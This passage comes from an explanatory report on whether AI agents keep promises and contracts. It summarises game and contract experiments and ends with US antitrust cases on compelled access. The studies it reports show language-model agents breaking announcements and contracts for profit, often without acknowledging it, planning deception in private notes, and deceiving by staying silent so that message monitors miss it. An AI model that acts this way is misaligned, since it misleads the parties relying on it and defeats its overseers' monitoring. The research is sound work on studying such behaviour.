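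A "win-win" deviation can still hurt B, because the category covers any profitable breach that leaves the group as a whole no worse off. If A raises its fee after B has adapted, A gains exactly what B loses, so the breach would count as win-win if group welfare were measured by total surplus. Shi and colleagues chose a separate measure of group welfare for each game, and they acknowledge that other measures could move some deviations from one category to another.

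### What the 56.6% means

Averaged over all models, games and group sizes, agents departed from the announced action in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29.4% for the smaller Qwen3 model to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, and group size made almost no difference.

The 56.6% figure partly reflects how Shi and colleagues set up the scenarios, which gave the agent each possible announcement equally often. An agent that ignores its announcement and never contributes to the shared pool breaks its word whenever it has announced more than 0, which happens in five scenarios out of six. In a game with two actions, an agent that always picks the same one breaks its word half the time. Over three games of each type, such an agent would average 66.7%, exactly what GPT-5-mini scored. The 56.6% is therefore not the chance that an agent will break a promise in ordinary use, but it does show that most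 of these models came closer to ignoring their announcements than to honouring them.

The shared-pool game separates the models most clearly, because every profitable deviation there harms the group. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and the larger Qwen3 model paid in less than they had announced in nearly every scenario where that was possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in a little under half of all scenarios, and the smaller Qwen3 model always paid in what it had announced. But in another game, the smaller Qwen3 model passed up about 80% of the opportunities to gain without hurting the group, so it may have kept its promises only because it failed to see the profit in breaking them. If so, more capable models would break promises like these more often.

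The prompt assigned each agent its promise, for instance "You publicly announced: catch 2 fish." Many of these were promises that a sensible agent would not make, since keeping them would destroy the lake. Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model faced the same choices, and they argue that models willing to abandon an assigned promise would probably abandon their own too. That doesn't necessarily follow, because an agent that chooses its own announcement can choose one it intends to keep. The ten buyers in Ellingsen and Johannesson's experiment who made explicit promises all kept them, and they may have promised only what they already intended to do.

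The experiment is closer to a case where a new instance of A takes over the gateway and learns from a file that its predecessor promised B a fee of 10. The results suggest that the new instance will often give the promise little weight if its instructions mention only profit, as these prompts did.

### Promises broken without comment

Shi and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.1, read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises and rate how aware of the breach each agent seemed. In 54% of cases, the reasoning either left out the announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging that the agent was departing from it. In another 30%, the agent described the change neutrally, for example as reconsidering. In the remaining 16%, the agent explicitly discussed breaking a promise or reasoned strategically about the announcement. In one of these cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had announced a catch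 of 0, took 5, and wrote that "there's no enforcement mechanism for announcements in the rules".

Much of the silence came from two small models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. Without them, the 54% falls to 42%, and for the larger Qwen3 model it was 21%. Shi and colleagues conclude that most breaches came from unreflective pursuit of payoff rather than deliberate deception. The evidence for that is fairly weak, because the prompt asked only for brief reasoning and some companies filter their models' reasoning before showing it to anyone. Some breaches may also have been mistakes. In one, the smaller Qwen3 model argued that it should keep its promise to catch nothing and then caught 5.

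A principal that searches its agent's reasoning for words like "lie" or "betray" would miss most of these breaches.

### Planned breaches in repeated games

*When Agents Lie* (2026), by the same four researchers and Bernhard Schölkopf, tests whether agents already intend to break a promise when they make it. Three models played six games for ten rounds each. In every round an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and then acted. An agent that broke its promise had planned to do so if its private plan already contained the action it took, and had changed course afterwards if the plan matched the announcement.

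In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of the breaches already appeared in the agents' private plans. The rate ranged from 0% to 98.6% for the same model depending on the game, so it is unwise to describe a model as generally honest or dishonest. These agents wrote their own announcements, which answers the main objection to the one-shot experiment, at least for some games.

If A already intends to charge 21 when it promises 10, the access seeker, B, gets no warning by asking A to confirm the fee before B adapts. But A's principal might read the plan and stop the breach before B spends its 8.

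In groups that mixed different models, some models treated announcements as binding and others did not. The resulting gap in earnings appeared in the first round and hadn't closed by the tenth. In theory, repeated interaction protects a promise only if the cheated party responds in a way that makes cheating unprofitable, which the losing models evidently didn't do within ten rounds.

Asking an agent for a private plan before its public statement might itself encourage planned deception. Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, tested this by removing the fixed stages. Agents running on GPT-5.4 gathered resources in a simulated world and talked freely, and their prompts mentioned neither deception nor strategy. When all the agents had compatible goals, 28.65% of their messages were deceptive, compared with 21.65% when their goals conflicted and 19.31% in mixed groups.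 If agents deceived only to get ahead of rivals, the rate should have been lowest when their goals were compatible.

In *The Structure of Deception*, a master's thesis that brings this work together, Shi (2026) reports that deception in the simulation was more closely tied to scarce resources than to the agents' goals. Agents that planned to deceive mostly did so by staying silent, which a monitor that reads their messages can't detect. At a gateway, A might say nothing about a planned closure while B spends resources adapting.

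Even when agents learn whom to distrust, they may not act on it. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five parties negotiate a series of projects while one of them secretly tried to prevent any agreement. The agents rated each other after every game, carried the ratings forward, and identified the saboteur within a few games. The ratings raised the rate of agreement by up to 23 percentage points, but only when the prompt explained how to use them. The experiment tested bargaining and involved no promises, but it suggests that B's instructions should say what to do about a controller that has broken a promise. Otherwise, B could record every breach by A and still adapt again the next month.

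### When somebody else calls off the promise

The agents in these games broke promises because they gained by it. The models in the team chat that Wei and colleagues studied had no such incentive, and how readily they dropped a promise depended on who called it off and how.

Without a written policy, Qwen3.8-27B dropped a promise in 97% of runs when the requester's manager directly cancelled it, and gpt-6.1-sol did so in 100%. It is debatable whether a manager may cancel a promise when no policy covers it. The effect of rank is clearer when a message only suggested that the task was no longer necessary. In that case, gpt-6.1-sol dropped the promise in 86% of runs if the message came from the manager and 22% if it came from an ordinary colleague. When a colleague reported that the requester had cancelled, gpt-6.1-sol checked with the requester in 89% of runs, but it never checked when the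 manager reported the same thing.

Models also often revived a promise that the requester had properly cancelled if a colleague then told them to go ahead after all. Five of the six models did so in at least two thirds of runs, while gpt-6.1-sol did so in 8%. Either mistake could harm an access seeker. A might cut B off because somebody claimed that B no longer needed the data, or keep charging B for access that B had given up.

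Wei and colleagues then supplied missing information to find out what caused the errors. A note naming the promise's recipient reduced unauthorised cancellations. But it made three models more likely to carry out promises that the recipient had already cancelled, because the note still listed them as open. Gemma-4-12B, for example, went ahead in 74% of such runs, up from 53%. When the note also recorded the cancellation, the rate fell to 32%.

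A ledger that the models kept themselves had a similar weakness. Without a policy on who may cancel a promise, the models recorded a colleague's unauthorised cancellation as valid in 42% to 85% of runs, and then acted on the false entry. The ledger became reliable only when combined with the policy, and mainly for the more capable models. An operator that wants its agent to keep promises therefore needs a rule about who may change a promise's status, and a record of the current status and who changed it.

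Every speaker in these chats was a legitimate colleague following a script, so the results don't measure how the models would respond to a competitor trying to get B cut off.

gpt-6.1-sol is newer than any of the nine models in the one-shot games, which date from 2024 and 2025. It never carried out a cancelled promise, and with the policy it handled 81% of cases entirely correctly. That suggests newer models are better at keeping track of what they owe. It doesn't show that they will honour a promise at a cost to themselves. In the hold-up games, the same model ignored the agreed price whenever the contract allowed it to. How it would behave after publicly promising to pay 15 is a separate question, and those games did not test it.

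### Shared reserves that nobody controls

Promises may work differently when agents share a reservoir than when they depend on a gateway. GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, was an early test with language models. Groups of agents repeatedly decided how much to take from a renewable resource, such as a stock of fish, and could talk between harvests. Most groups still used up the resource, but groups that could not talk did worse.

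A more recent paper, *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), describes an experiment in which the agents could not talk to each other. Four copies of one model acted as households that generate electricity by day and use it at night. Each household was short by 2.75 kilowatt-hours a night, or 11 for all four. They could draw on a shared reserve that held up to 60 kilowatt-hours and started half full, the level at which it refilled fastest. A household could also use less, put some of its daytime surplus into the reserve, or buy from the grid. Each agent's prompt included an instruction to keep its household supplied and a warning that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity, but no instruction to cooperate.

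The researchers varied how fast the reserve refilled. The table shows how far the reserve was below the level at which it refills fastest, on average over 24 rounds. The columns compare the households' combined need with the most the reserve could regain in a round.

| Model | Need is 80% of peak refill | 100% | 110% | 120% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 0% | 13.2% | 39.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0% | 0.5% | 24.1% | 45.5% |
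| Grok-4.3 | 0% | 0% | 35.5% | 57.6% |

The agents left the reserve in good condition as long as it could refill fast enough. Once need exceeded the peak refill rate, all three models drained it. In the scarcest setting, the reserve became effectively empty in 29 of 30 runs, typically between rounds 14 and 20. Almost all of the cost came in the second half of the run, when the four agents had to buy more electricity from the grid.

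They could have avoided this with a small sacrifice. In the scarcest setting, the reserve could regain about 9.2 a round and the households needed 11. If each had cut its use by roughly 0.5 kilowatt-hours, less than 5% of its nightly demand, the reserve would have stayed approximately steady. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues confirmed by calculation that a shared policy could have sustained it under the same rules.

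Self-interest alone doesn't explain the failure either. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated that agents who care only about their own supply would preserve the reserve if they gave each round 95% of the weight of the round before, but would drain it at 90%. The models behaved roughly like the 90% agents, as if d, the weight that A gives to next month's income, were too low. The researchers caution that poor planning or a misunderstanding of how the reserve refills would look the same.

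Higher reasoning effort cut Gemini's shortfall in the scarcest setting from 45.5% to 10.2% but did not help the other two models. All three came out after the models in the one-shot games, so these results give no sign that the problem has gone away in newer models. However, two of the three are small versions, and a stronger model might plan further ahead.

Since the agents couldn't communicate, this experiment can't show whether an agreement to cut back would have held. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) gives some evidence that announcements help even when agents lie. Its agents shared a living environment that they could exhaust, and they could also attack one another. When agents declared their future actions, the risk of extinction fell, but conflict did not. Agents deceived each other even without permission to lie, and explicit permission led mainly to more bluffing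 and diversion. The environment also lasted better when agents remembered each other's reputations and could see its current condition.

Announcements that nobody enforces can help agents that share a reservoir, because those agents want some of the same things. If three fishers each announce a catch of 3, the total is nine, and one more fish would destroy the lake. An agent that expects the others to keep their word does best by keeping its own, since taking a fourth fish would leave it with nothing. The energy reserve has no such sharp limit. An agent that takes a little extra gains at once, and all four share the loss later, so an agreement to cut back would be more tempting to break. The gateway is the hardest case, because the more firmly B believes that the fee will be 10, the safer it is for A to charge 21.

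## Experiments on contracts between AI agents

A written contract is no more binding than an announcement if either side can ignore it without penalty. In ContractSim, a test by Sajja and colleagues, two agents agree on a supply contract in plain language and then decide each week whether to carry it out. CT-Bench, the board game by Wyse and colleagues, also includes contracts in which software makes the agreed payments and the agents can't stop it. Together, the two tests suggest that an access seeker should care more about who carries out a contract than about what the controller signs.

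### A supply contract that nobody enforces

ContractSim's main scenario is an 11-week catering deal. A customer with a budget of $200 wants pizza, pasta and soup from a caterer. The customer can pay in the six odd-numbered weeks and the caterer cooks in the five even-numbered ones, so the last move is always a payment. In the most uncertain version, mozzarella costs $1 or $3 with equal chance, an order of six units may arrive as three, and up to two units of each ingredient spoil between deliveries. Only the caterer sees these setbacks. Once they sign, the two can't talk or renegotiate, and if one side breaches the contract, the other can only stop performing.

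Sajja and colleagues compare the models with three reference players, ordinary programs that calculate their moves. The Rational Complier earns as much as it can while keeping the contract with at least 95% probability, assuming the other side keeps it too. The Rational Exploiter does whatever earns most against a complier. In this game it does nothing, since a caterer whose customer always pays earns most by never buying ingredients. The Rational Conditional Complier follows the strategy that B used under repeated dealing, and stops paying or delivering once it sees a breach.

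Conditional compliance protects the side that moves second much better than the side that moves first. The customer pays before the first delivery, so a caterer that takes the payment and never cooks earns $56.30 on average from a conditional complier, compared with $49.00 for performing honestly. A customer that never pays keeps its $200 but gets no food, when it could have had money and meals worth about $344. In the gateway example, B is in the customer's position.

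### How often the agents breached

Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol each performed 180 contracts in each role against each reference player. They were instructed to maximise their own payoff. Sajja and colleagues generated the contracts, so no agent had negotiated the terms it had to keep. Similarly, Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements in their study.

The table shows how often each model breached first against the Rational Conditional Complier, a partner that would have cooperated to the end. It also shows how many of those breaches Claude Opus 5.5 classified as deliberate after reading the agents' reasoning.

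| Player | Breached as customer | Deliberate | Breached as caterer | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 89.6% | 41.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 96.3% | 16.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 94.9% | 28.9% | 50.0% |
| Rational Conditional Complier | 0% | – | 2.8% | – |

GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the final payment once the caterer had delivered everything. It made about 83% of the payments it owed and ended up with about $22 more than the reference customer. This is the known-last-round problem from the theory of repeated dealing, except that the reference caterer reacts only to breaches it has already seen, so it doesn't stop cooking early.

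The caterers breached for more varied reasons. One Claude Opus 5 caterer delivered on time until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredient costs, then stopped because it judged that it would lose less money by giving up the payments than by delivering. Most of Gemini's breaches as a caterer were planning failures, in which it meant to deliver but ran short of ingredients or cash. Gemini also earned less in that role than the reference caterer did, so it didn't profit from breaching.

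Sajja and colleagues tested whether the agents breached because the contracts were hard to keep. They varied the chance that a careful caterer could meet the terms from 55% to 95% and added clauses that excused some shortfalls. The agents still breached at similar rates.

The share of breaches labeled deliberate calls for some caution, because one model assigned the labels in a single pass and 63 of Sol's 162 breaches as a customer had no reasoning to read. Even so, the result differs sharply from that of the one-shot games by Shi and colleagues, in which agents mostly broke their announcements without acknowledging it. The ContractSim agents were newer, had more room to reason, and had a full contract in front of them.

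All three models were much better at protecting themselves. Against the Rational Exploiter, they stopped performing in 89.5% to 100% of the games where their partner breached first. Claude Opus 5 was the slowest to react, losing about $20 on average as a caterer before it stopped, while Sol lost nothing.

### The same contract in an AI hosting business

Sajja and colleagues also retold the game as a hotel cleaning contract and as an AI hosting contract, in which a start-up buys fine-tuning, model hosting and inference from a provider that reserves processors and memory. The rules and odds stayed the same, but the size of the sums changed, with hosting prices a thousand times those in the catering version.

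| Model | Catering | Hotel cleaning | AI hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.0% | 43.8% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 24.2% | 22.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.0% | 63.1% | 70.2% |

These rates cover only breaches that came before any breach by the partner. They combine both roles and all three reference partners in one highly uncertain environment, so they don't match the earlier table. Sajja and colleagues describe the models' behaviour as qualitatively consistent across the stories, and the models rank the same in each. But Claude Opus 5 breached far more often in the hosting story than in the catering one, which is a large change for a new cover story and larger numbers. The hosting story is also the closest to a controller that sells computing capacity. Testing an agent on data contracts would be a better guide to how it will treat a data customer than testing it on other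 kinds of contract.

### What one added sentence can do

Sajja and colleagues then added a sentence to the tested agent's goal and changed nothing else. One version was a prohibition that told the agent to "avoid unilaterally violating the contract" and to plan ahead so that nothing would force it to do so. The other described an incentive, telling the agent that it was "in a repeated game" and that a violation "may result in you losing out on future opportunities" to make contracts with the same partner.

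Both additions cut breaches sharply, to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The reference caterer also breached 2.8% of the time, through bad luck, so the low end is about as good as a careful caterer can do. A third addition, which only advised the agent to plan ahead and consider several outcomes, had no significant effect. That fits the finding that most of the customers' breaches were deliberate.

Complying lowered the models' payoffs. With both additions in place, their payoffs as customers fell to about the reference customer's, so most of their earlier advantage had come from breaching. Gemini stayed ahead as a customer only because it continued to breach. As caterers, the models fell well below the reference caterer, probably because they were worse at buying the right amount of ingredients when prices and deliveries were uncertain. A controller is in the caterer's position, so a principal that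 instructs its agent to keep every promise may lose more by doing so than theory suggests.

The incentive described in the prompt was not real, because no later contract followed and the agent lost nothing by breaching. The experiment therefore shows that agents respond to a warning about lost business, but not that they would foresee the loss without one. B also can't rely on A having been warned, because A's principal chooses A's instructions and profits when A breaches, and B normally can't see whether A's prompt contains the warning. Sajja and colleagues conclude that reliable compliance will need real institutional incentives, since principals may otherwise encourage breaches.

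If this game were genuinely repeated, compliance could last even if the agents gave the next contract little weight. Sajja and colleagues prove that compliance can last if each side's weight on the next contract is at least (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff from breaching, R the payoff when both comply and P the payoff when neither performs. In the gateway example, A's threshold is (21 − 10)/(21 − 0), or about 0.52. For Sol as a customer, T is about 366, R about 344 and P is 200, so the threshold is only about 0.13, because withholding the last payment gains little compared with what the next contract is worth. The result assumes that the dealings have no known end and that both sides detect every breach.

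They also show that keeping a contract can be rational even in a single deal, if an agent can commit to a plan that the other side sees before signing. The other side won't sign with an agent it knows will exploit it, so a plan to comply earns more. This argument doesn't rule out small breaches. If B foresees that A will raise the fee from 10 to 13, B still gains 1 by adapting, so A can plan a modest breach without losing the deal.

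### The terms the agents chose

The negotiation stage tested whether agents write good contracts. Pairs of models bargained for up to 50 rounds and reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. When prices and deliveries were certain, their contracts were close to the best available. In the least favourable environment, only three of the nine pairings produced contracts that on average left both sides better off than no deal. A simple program that started with a high demand and conceded as the deadline approached did better than the models.

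No agreement included any of the optional clauses for handling a shortfall, such as carrying it over to the next delivery or deducting it from the next payment. If language models made long contracts easy to draft, we would expect the agents to include such clauses. Adding a warning about the risk of default led them to do so, but the clauses did little to make the contracts easier to keep.

### Contracts between learning programs

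Research on contracts that software enforces is older than language-model agents. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studied reinforcement learning programs, which learn by trial and error to maximise a reward. The programs could agree on a formal contract that moves reward from one to another under stated conditions. In the gateway example, a contract could transfer 12 from A to B whenever A charges 21. A would then keep only 9 if it charged 21, so it would charge 10.

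Christoffersen and colleagues proved that, with a rich enough set of possible contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is socially optimal. In other words, any outcome that rational players could reach by reasoning back from the end of the game gives them the largest possible combined reward. Repeated dealing doesn't guarantee this. The proof covers only games in which everyone can see the full state of play, so it doesn't apply when B can't tell whether the gateway is overloaded or A is slowing it down. The researchers also had to develop a special training method before their programs reliably learned to use contracts well. A journal version, with Andreas Haupt as first author, followed in 2024.

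In most of this early work, the agents bargained over a single number in a fixed contract. CT-Bench instead lets language models negotiate the terms themselves.

### Paying for each other's moves

Each of the 80 boards in CT-Bench has 16 squares, and entering a square uses up a chip of the matching colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips. A player who reaches the far corner earns 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and a player who doesn't gets nothing. On some boards both players can reach the corner without the other's help, on others neither can, and on the rest only one can.

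Players can promise to pay for a number of each other's moves, but nothing enforces these promises without a contract. Wyse and colleagues tested six models, each prompted to be selfish and playing against a copy of itself. On average, 32% of the promised payments failed.

The contracts come in three forms. In each, the players negotiate for up to eight turns before anyone moves.

- **Code.** The players agree which squares each will pay for. A judge model turns the agreement into a structured list, and both players must accept it. When a player enters a listed square, the software transfers the chip.
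- **Plain language.** The players negotiate the same kind of deal, but the conversation itself is the contract. At each move, the judge model reads it and decides whether the deal covers the move. If so, the software transfers the chip.
- **Shared points.** The players agree how many of the 20 points each will give the other for finishing. The software transfers those points at the end but doesn't enforce any promise to pay for moves.

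The table gives the two players' combined score as a share of the maximum.

| Model | Promised payments that failed | No contract | Shared points | Plain language | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Llama Maverick | 13% | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 39% | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
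| Llama Scout | 53% | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| All models | 32% | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

Code contracts helped most where the agents had done worst without them. The improvement came from replacing promises, because the agents were no more honest about the promises they made outside the contract. They made 38% fewer of these promises but still broke 29% of them, and Qwen-3-30B still broke 94% of its own.

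When GPT-4.1 played Qwen-3-30B on boards where each player needed the other and Qwen moved first, GPT-4.1 kept 79% of its promises and Qwen kept 6%. GPT-4.1 averaged 3 points in those games and Qwen averaged 52. With a code contract, the averages rose to 49 for GPT-4.1 and 65 for Qwen, so the model that had broken most of its promises also scored higher.

### Who gains when one side needs the other

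On boards where only one player could finish alone, code contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% and left the stronger player's about the same. The stronger player could have demanded payment for its help, but in about half of these contracts each side covered an equal number of squares. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models settled for balance because they failed to work out a better contract and the new route it would open.

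Contracts for points made the imbalance much easier to exploit. On 39% of these boards, only one player received any points from the other. GPT-4.1, in the stronger position, gained a net 12.9 points when it could see how much the other player depended on it, and only 5.1 when it couldn't. An access seeker that has to reveal how much it needs a resource will probably have to give up more to get it.

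Some boards also contain a small version of the gateway. If both squares next to the goal are the same colour, one player controls the other's last step. Once the controlling player has secured its own route, it no longer needs its partner and can break its promise. Without a contract, controlling players broke 30% of their promises at this point. Under the points contract, which is designed to give both players a stake in the outcome and can reward controlling players when their partner finishes, they broke 21%, a modest improvement.

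### When a plain-language contract is worse than none

The plain-language contract hurt the three models that had done best without a contract and helped the three that had done worst. Its failure was clearest on boards that neither player could finish alone. Both players finished 61% of those games without a contract, 46% with a plain-language contract and 79% with a code contract.

Wyse and colleagues found that plain-language and coded contracts covered about the same number of squares, roughly 2.6 per game, or 1.3 per player. Each player needed two chips from the other, so they had to make more deals during play. After a plain-language contract, players proposed 1.4 such deals per game and accepted 0.7. After a coded contract, they proposed 3.0 and accepted 1.4. When models declined to trade, they cited the existing contract in 94% of cases under plain language and 74% under code. Wyse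 and colleagues conclude that the agents relied too heavily on the plain-language agreement and didn't notice that it was incomplete.

The judge model probably wasn't the cause. It made three mistakes in the 1,155 moves it approved, each time confusing neighbouring squares, although that count excludes moves it wrongly rejected. A more important difference may be that the coded version gave both players a list of squares to check and accept, while the plain-language version had no such step. Part of the advantage of code may therefore come from having an exact shared record, which the parties could also write in ordinary language.

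An agreement can harm B by leading it to overlook terms the agreement leaves out. Suppose A and B agree on access and a fee but not on speed. If B treats the contract as complete, it may never ask for a minimum speed, though it would have negotiated one without a contract.

### The penalty for a promise the agent can't pay for

A coded contract can transfer a chip only if the player who promised it still has one. If the player doesn't, its score immediately falls to zero. This is the harshest penalty the game allows, and it removes the incentive to spend promised chips on something else.

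The rule is reasonable in CT-Bench because nothing there is uncertain. Both players know the board and their chips, so a player that can't pay has planned badly or acted in bad faith. In ContractSim, even the reference caterer breached 2.8% of the time through bad luck, and a rule like this would take all its income each time. A gateway that goes down in a power cut would also be punished for bad luck. Wyse and colleagues acknowledge that coded contracts may do worse in volatile environments where nobody can foresee every outcome. Neither experiment shows how well a coded contract handles bad luck, because CT-Bench has no uncertainty and ContractSim doesn't enforce its contracts.

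CT-Bench's evidence is also narrower than ContractSim's. Its six models are older, and all except GPT-4.1 played each board only once under each contract. When Wyse and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 five times per board, the ranking of the contracts stayed the same.

### Contracts compared with mediators and reputation

Mechanisms other than contracts can also change agents' incentives. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four mechanisms across six models and four games in which each player gains by letting the others down. Without any mechanism, all the models consistently did so. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a shared-pool game, a pricing game called the traveler's dilemma, and a trust game that resembles hold-up. In the trust game, both players earn 10 if the first invests and the second shares the return, but the second can keep everything, earning 20 and leaving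 the first with nothing.

A contract in this study is an agreed payment between players that depends on what they do. In the trust game, the second player will share if it must pay the investor more than 10 for keeping everything. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns 0. A contract that makes a lone defector pay the cooperator more than 1 makes cooperation the better choice, whatever the other player does.

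A mediator is a third party that acts, according to a public plan, for any player who delegates its decision. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could cooperate for both players if both delegate and defect for a player who delegates alone. A player then loses nothing by delegating, and both do best if both delegate. This requires no payments, but the mediator must be able to act in the players' place, so A and B would have to give a third party control of the gateway.

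In one of the other two mechanisms, the same players meet again and remember what happened. In the other, players meet new partners and can see their records. Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation among capable models. Cooperation based on repeated play deteriorated drastically when partners varied, so it may not hold up in markets where agents deal with many strangers. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which models with higher payoffs become more common. Cooperation under the mechanisms rose because cooperating now led to higher payoffs. Most of the agents' stated reasons referred at least partly to their own payoff, so the mechanisms didn't depend on goodwill.

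The rules of the experiment guaranteed enforcement, as they did for the option contracts that worked in the hold-up games. Tewolde and colleagues did not test fines separately, but their contracts come close because a payment owed for harmful conduct works like a fine. The difference is that the money goes to the injured player, who is harder to buy off than an outsider.

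## Court decisions on compelled access to essential facilities

In the experiments where contracts worked, either software moved the money or the rules made a breach impossible. If A closes a real gateway, B has to take A's principal to court. It can sue for breach of contract, which depends on what the two agreed. It can also sue under competition (antitrust) law, which occasionally forces a firm to share a resource with a rival even if the firm never promised to.

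*The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (Hovenkamp, 2022) starts from the general rule that a firm may choose whom it deals with. In the United States, the exceptions come from the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that restrain trade (section 1) and monopolising a market (section 2). Lawyers call a resource that a firm may have to share an essential facility.

### The railways into St. Louis

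The doctrine grew out of the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912). Twenty-four railways reached St. Louis but none passed through it, because it was too expensive for each to build its own bridge over the Mississippi. For a time, trains crossed on two toll bridges and a ferry for railway cars, which were separate systems with their own connecting tracks. Then a company jointly owned by some of the railways took over all three. By the time the government sued, fourteen railways owned the company, and the others had to use its tracks but had no say in running them.

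Congress had tried to prevent this when it authorised the second bridge, by barring shareholders in any other bridge company from owning shares in the new one. A later act removed the bar, and the combined company soon controlled both bridges. Moore and Hart's point that parties can always replace their contracts applies to statutes too.

The owners argued that outsiders could already use the terminals for the same charges the owners paid. The judges largely accepted that this was the practice, but found no provision that entitled outsiders to it, so the owners could end it at any time. Any one of the fourteen owners could also veto a new member.

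The government wanted the company broken up, but the Supreme Court preferred to keep the benefits of a single system. It gave the owners ninety days to propose a plan for admitting any railway as a co-owner on equal terms and serving those that didn't join on terms as nearly equal as possible. The trial court would settle disputes and would split up the three systems if the owners failed to agree on a plan.

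The St. Louis terminal case is a limited precedent for compelled access. The judges relied heavily on the city's unusual geography, and wrote that railways elsewhere could ordinarily keep a shared terminal to themselves because others could build their own. The owners had also acted together and bought up competing systems. John Taladay, a competition lawyer who contributed to the CPI Antitrust Chronicle's *Essential Digital Facilities* (2023), therefore classes the case as a group boycott. A single firm that built its own gateway is in a stronger position to refuse access.

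### Power lines and telephone lines

In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), a single company controlled the only transmission lines available to towns that needed wholesale power. Otter Tail sold electricity to households and businesses in 465 of the 510 towns in its area, under franchises lasting 10 to 20 years. When the franchises expired, some towns voted to run their own supply. Otter Tail refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry power from other suppliers. The town of Elbow Lake built its own generating plant, while the town of Hankinson gave up and renewed the franchise.

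The U.S. Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that Otter Tail had used its monopoly to shut out competition. Otter Tail had argued that its business would decline without these methods, because more towns would leave. The majority answered that, under the Sherman Act, a firm is expected to protect itself with better service and lower costs. The Court upheld an order to sell and carry power, with future connections subject to the federal power regulator's approval. The dissenters noted that Congress had considered making utilities carry power for anyone who asked and had decided against it.

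Otter Tail broke no promise, since its franchises with the towns had expired. It lost the case because it controlled the only transmission lines, could have served the towns, and refused in order to keep them as customers.

Neither decision used the phrase "essential facilities doctrine". Guggenberger (2021), in *The Essential Facilities Doctrine in the Digital Economy*, traces the name to a 1977 appeal over a football stadium in Washington. The usual test comes from *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co* (1983), decided by the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. MCI sold long-distance calls, which it could complete only through AT&T's local networks, and AT&T had refused to connect it. The table applies the test's four conditions to the gateway.

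| What the access seeker must show | In MCI's case | In the gateway example |
|---|---|---|
| A monopolist controls the facility | AT&T owned the local networks | Unlikely if many gateways sell similar data |
| A competitor can't reasonably duplicate it | MCI couldn't run its own wires to every home | B could adapt to another gateway for about 8 |
| The monopolist denied a competitor its use | AT&T refused an adequate connection | A denies access if it cancels B's key, but B may not be a competitor |
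| Providing access is feasible | AT&T could have made the connection | Easy to show, because A agreed to serve B |

The last condition also gives the controller a defence. According to Guggenberger, a later Seventh Circuit decision read it as covering any legitimate business reason for refusing access.

B will usually fail to meet the first condition. Taladay notes that American courts typically look for a market share above 70% and almost never find monopoly power below 50%. A has a hold over B because B has already spent 8, and this can happen even if A has only 1% of the market.

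One line of cases comes closer to B's problem. In a 1992 case about spare parts for Kodak copiers, the Supreme Court accepted that a single brand can be its own market when customers are locked into it. *How Antitrust and Unfair Competition Laws Affect Platform Providers' Relationships With ISVs*, a note by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, explains that such claims typically require a market imperfection that kept buyers from seeing how their first choice would limit later ones. B would struggle to meet that requirement because it knew before it spent its 8 that the adaptation would work with only one gateway. It would have a better argument if A had hidden a plan to raise the fee.

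### When a controller ends cooperation it chose

Among American cases, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985) involves the conduct closest to reneging. Aspen Skiing owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and Highlands owned the fourth. A joint ticket dating from 1962, when three independent companies each ran one mountain, let skiers move freely between the mountains for six days.

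After a dispute over how to divide the revenue, Aspen Skiing withdrew from the joint ticket. As Hovenkamp recounts, Highlands then offered to buy Aspen Skiing's lift tickets at the full retail price and bundle them with its own, but Aspen Skiing refused. Few visitors wanted to spend a week on one small mountain, and Highlands' share of skiing in Aspen fell from about 20% to 11% in four years. Highlands couldn't open more mountains, because developing most suitable land required approval from the United States Forest Service and the county was limiting growth.

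Highlands won a jury verdict, which the Supreme Court upheld without deciding whether an essential facilities doctrine existed. The decision depended on Aspen Skiing's motive. The company had turned away customers who would have paid full price, which suggested that it was accepting a loss to weaken a rival.

The judges treated the years of cooperation as evidence, rather than enforcing a promise to continue the joint ticket. An arrangement that both firms had kept up voluntarily was presumably practical and profitable, and Aspen Skiing couldn't convincingly explain why it had ended the arrangement. A record of dealings with A would help B in the same way, but only after B had met the other requirements of a monopoly case.

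### How *Trinko* narrowed the American rule

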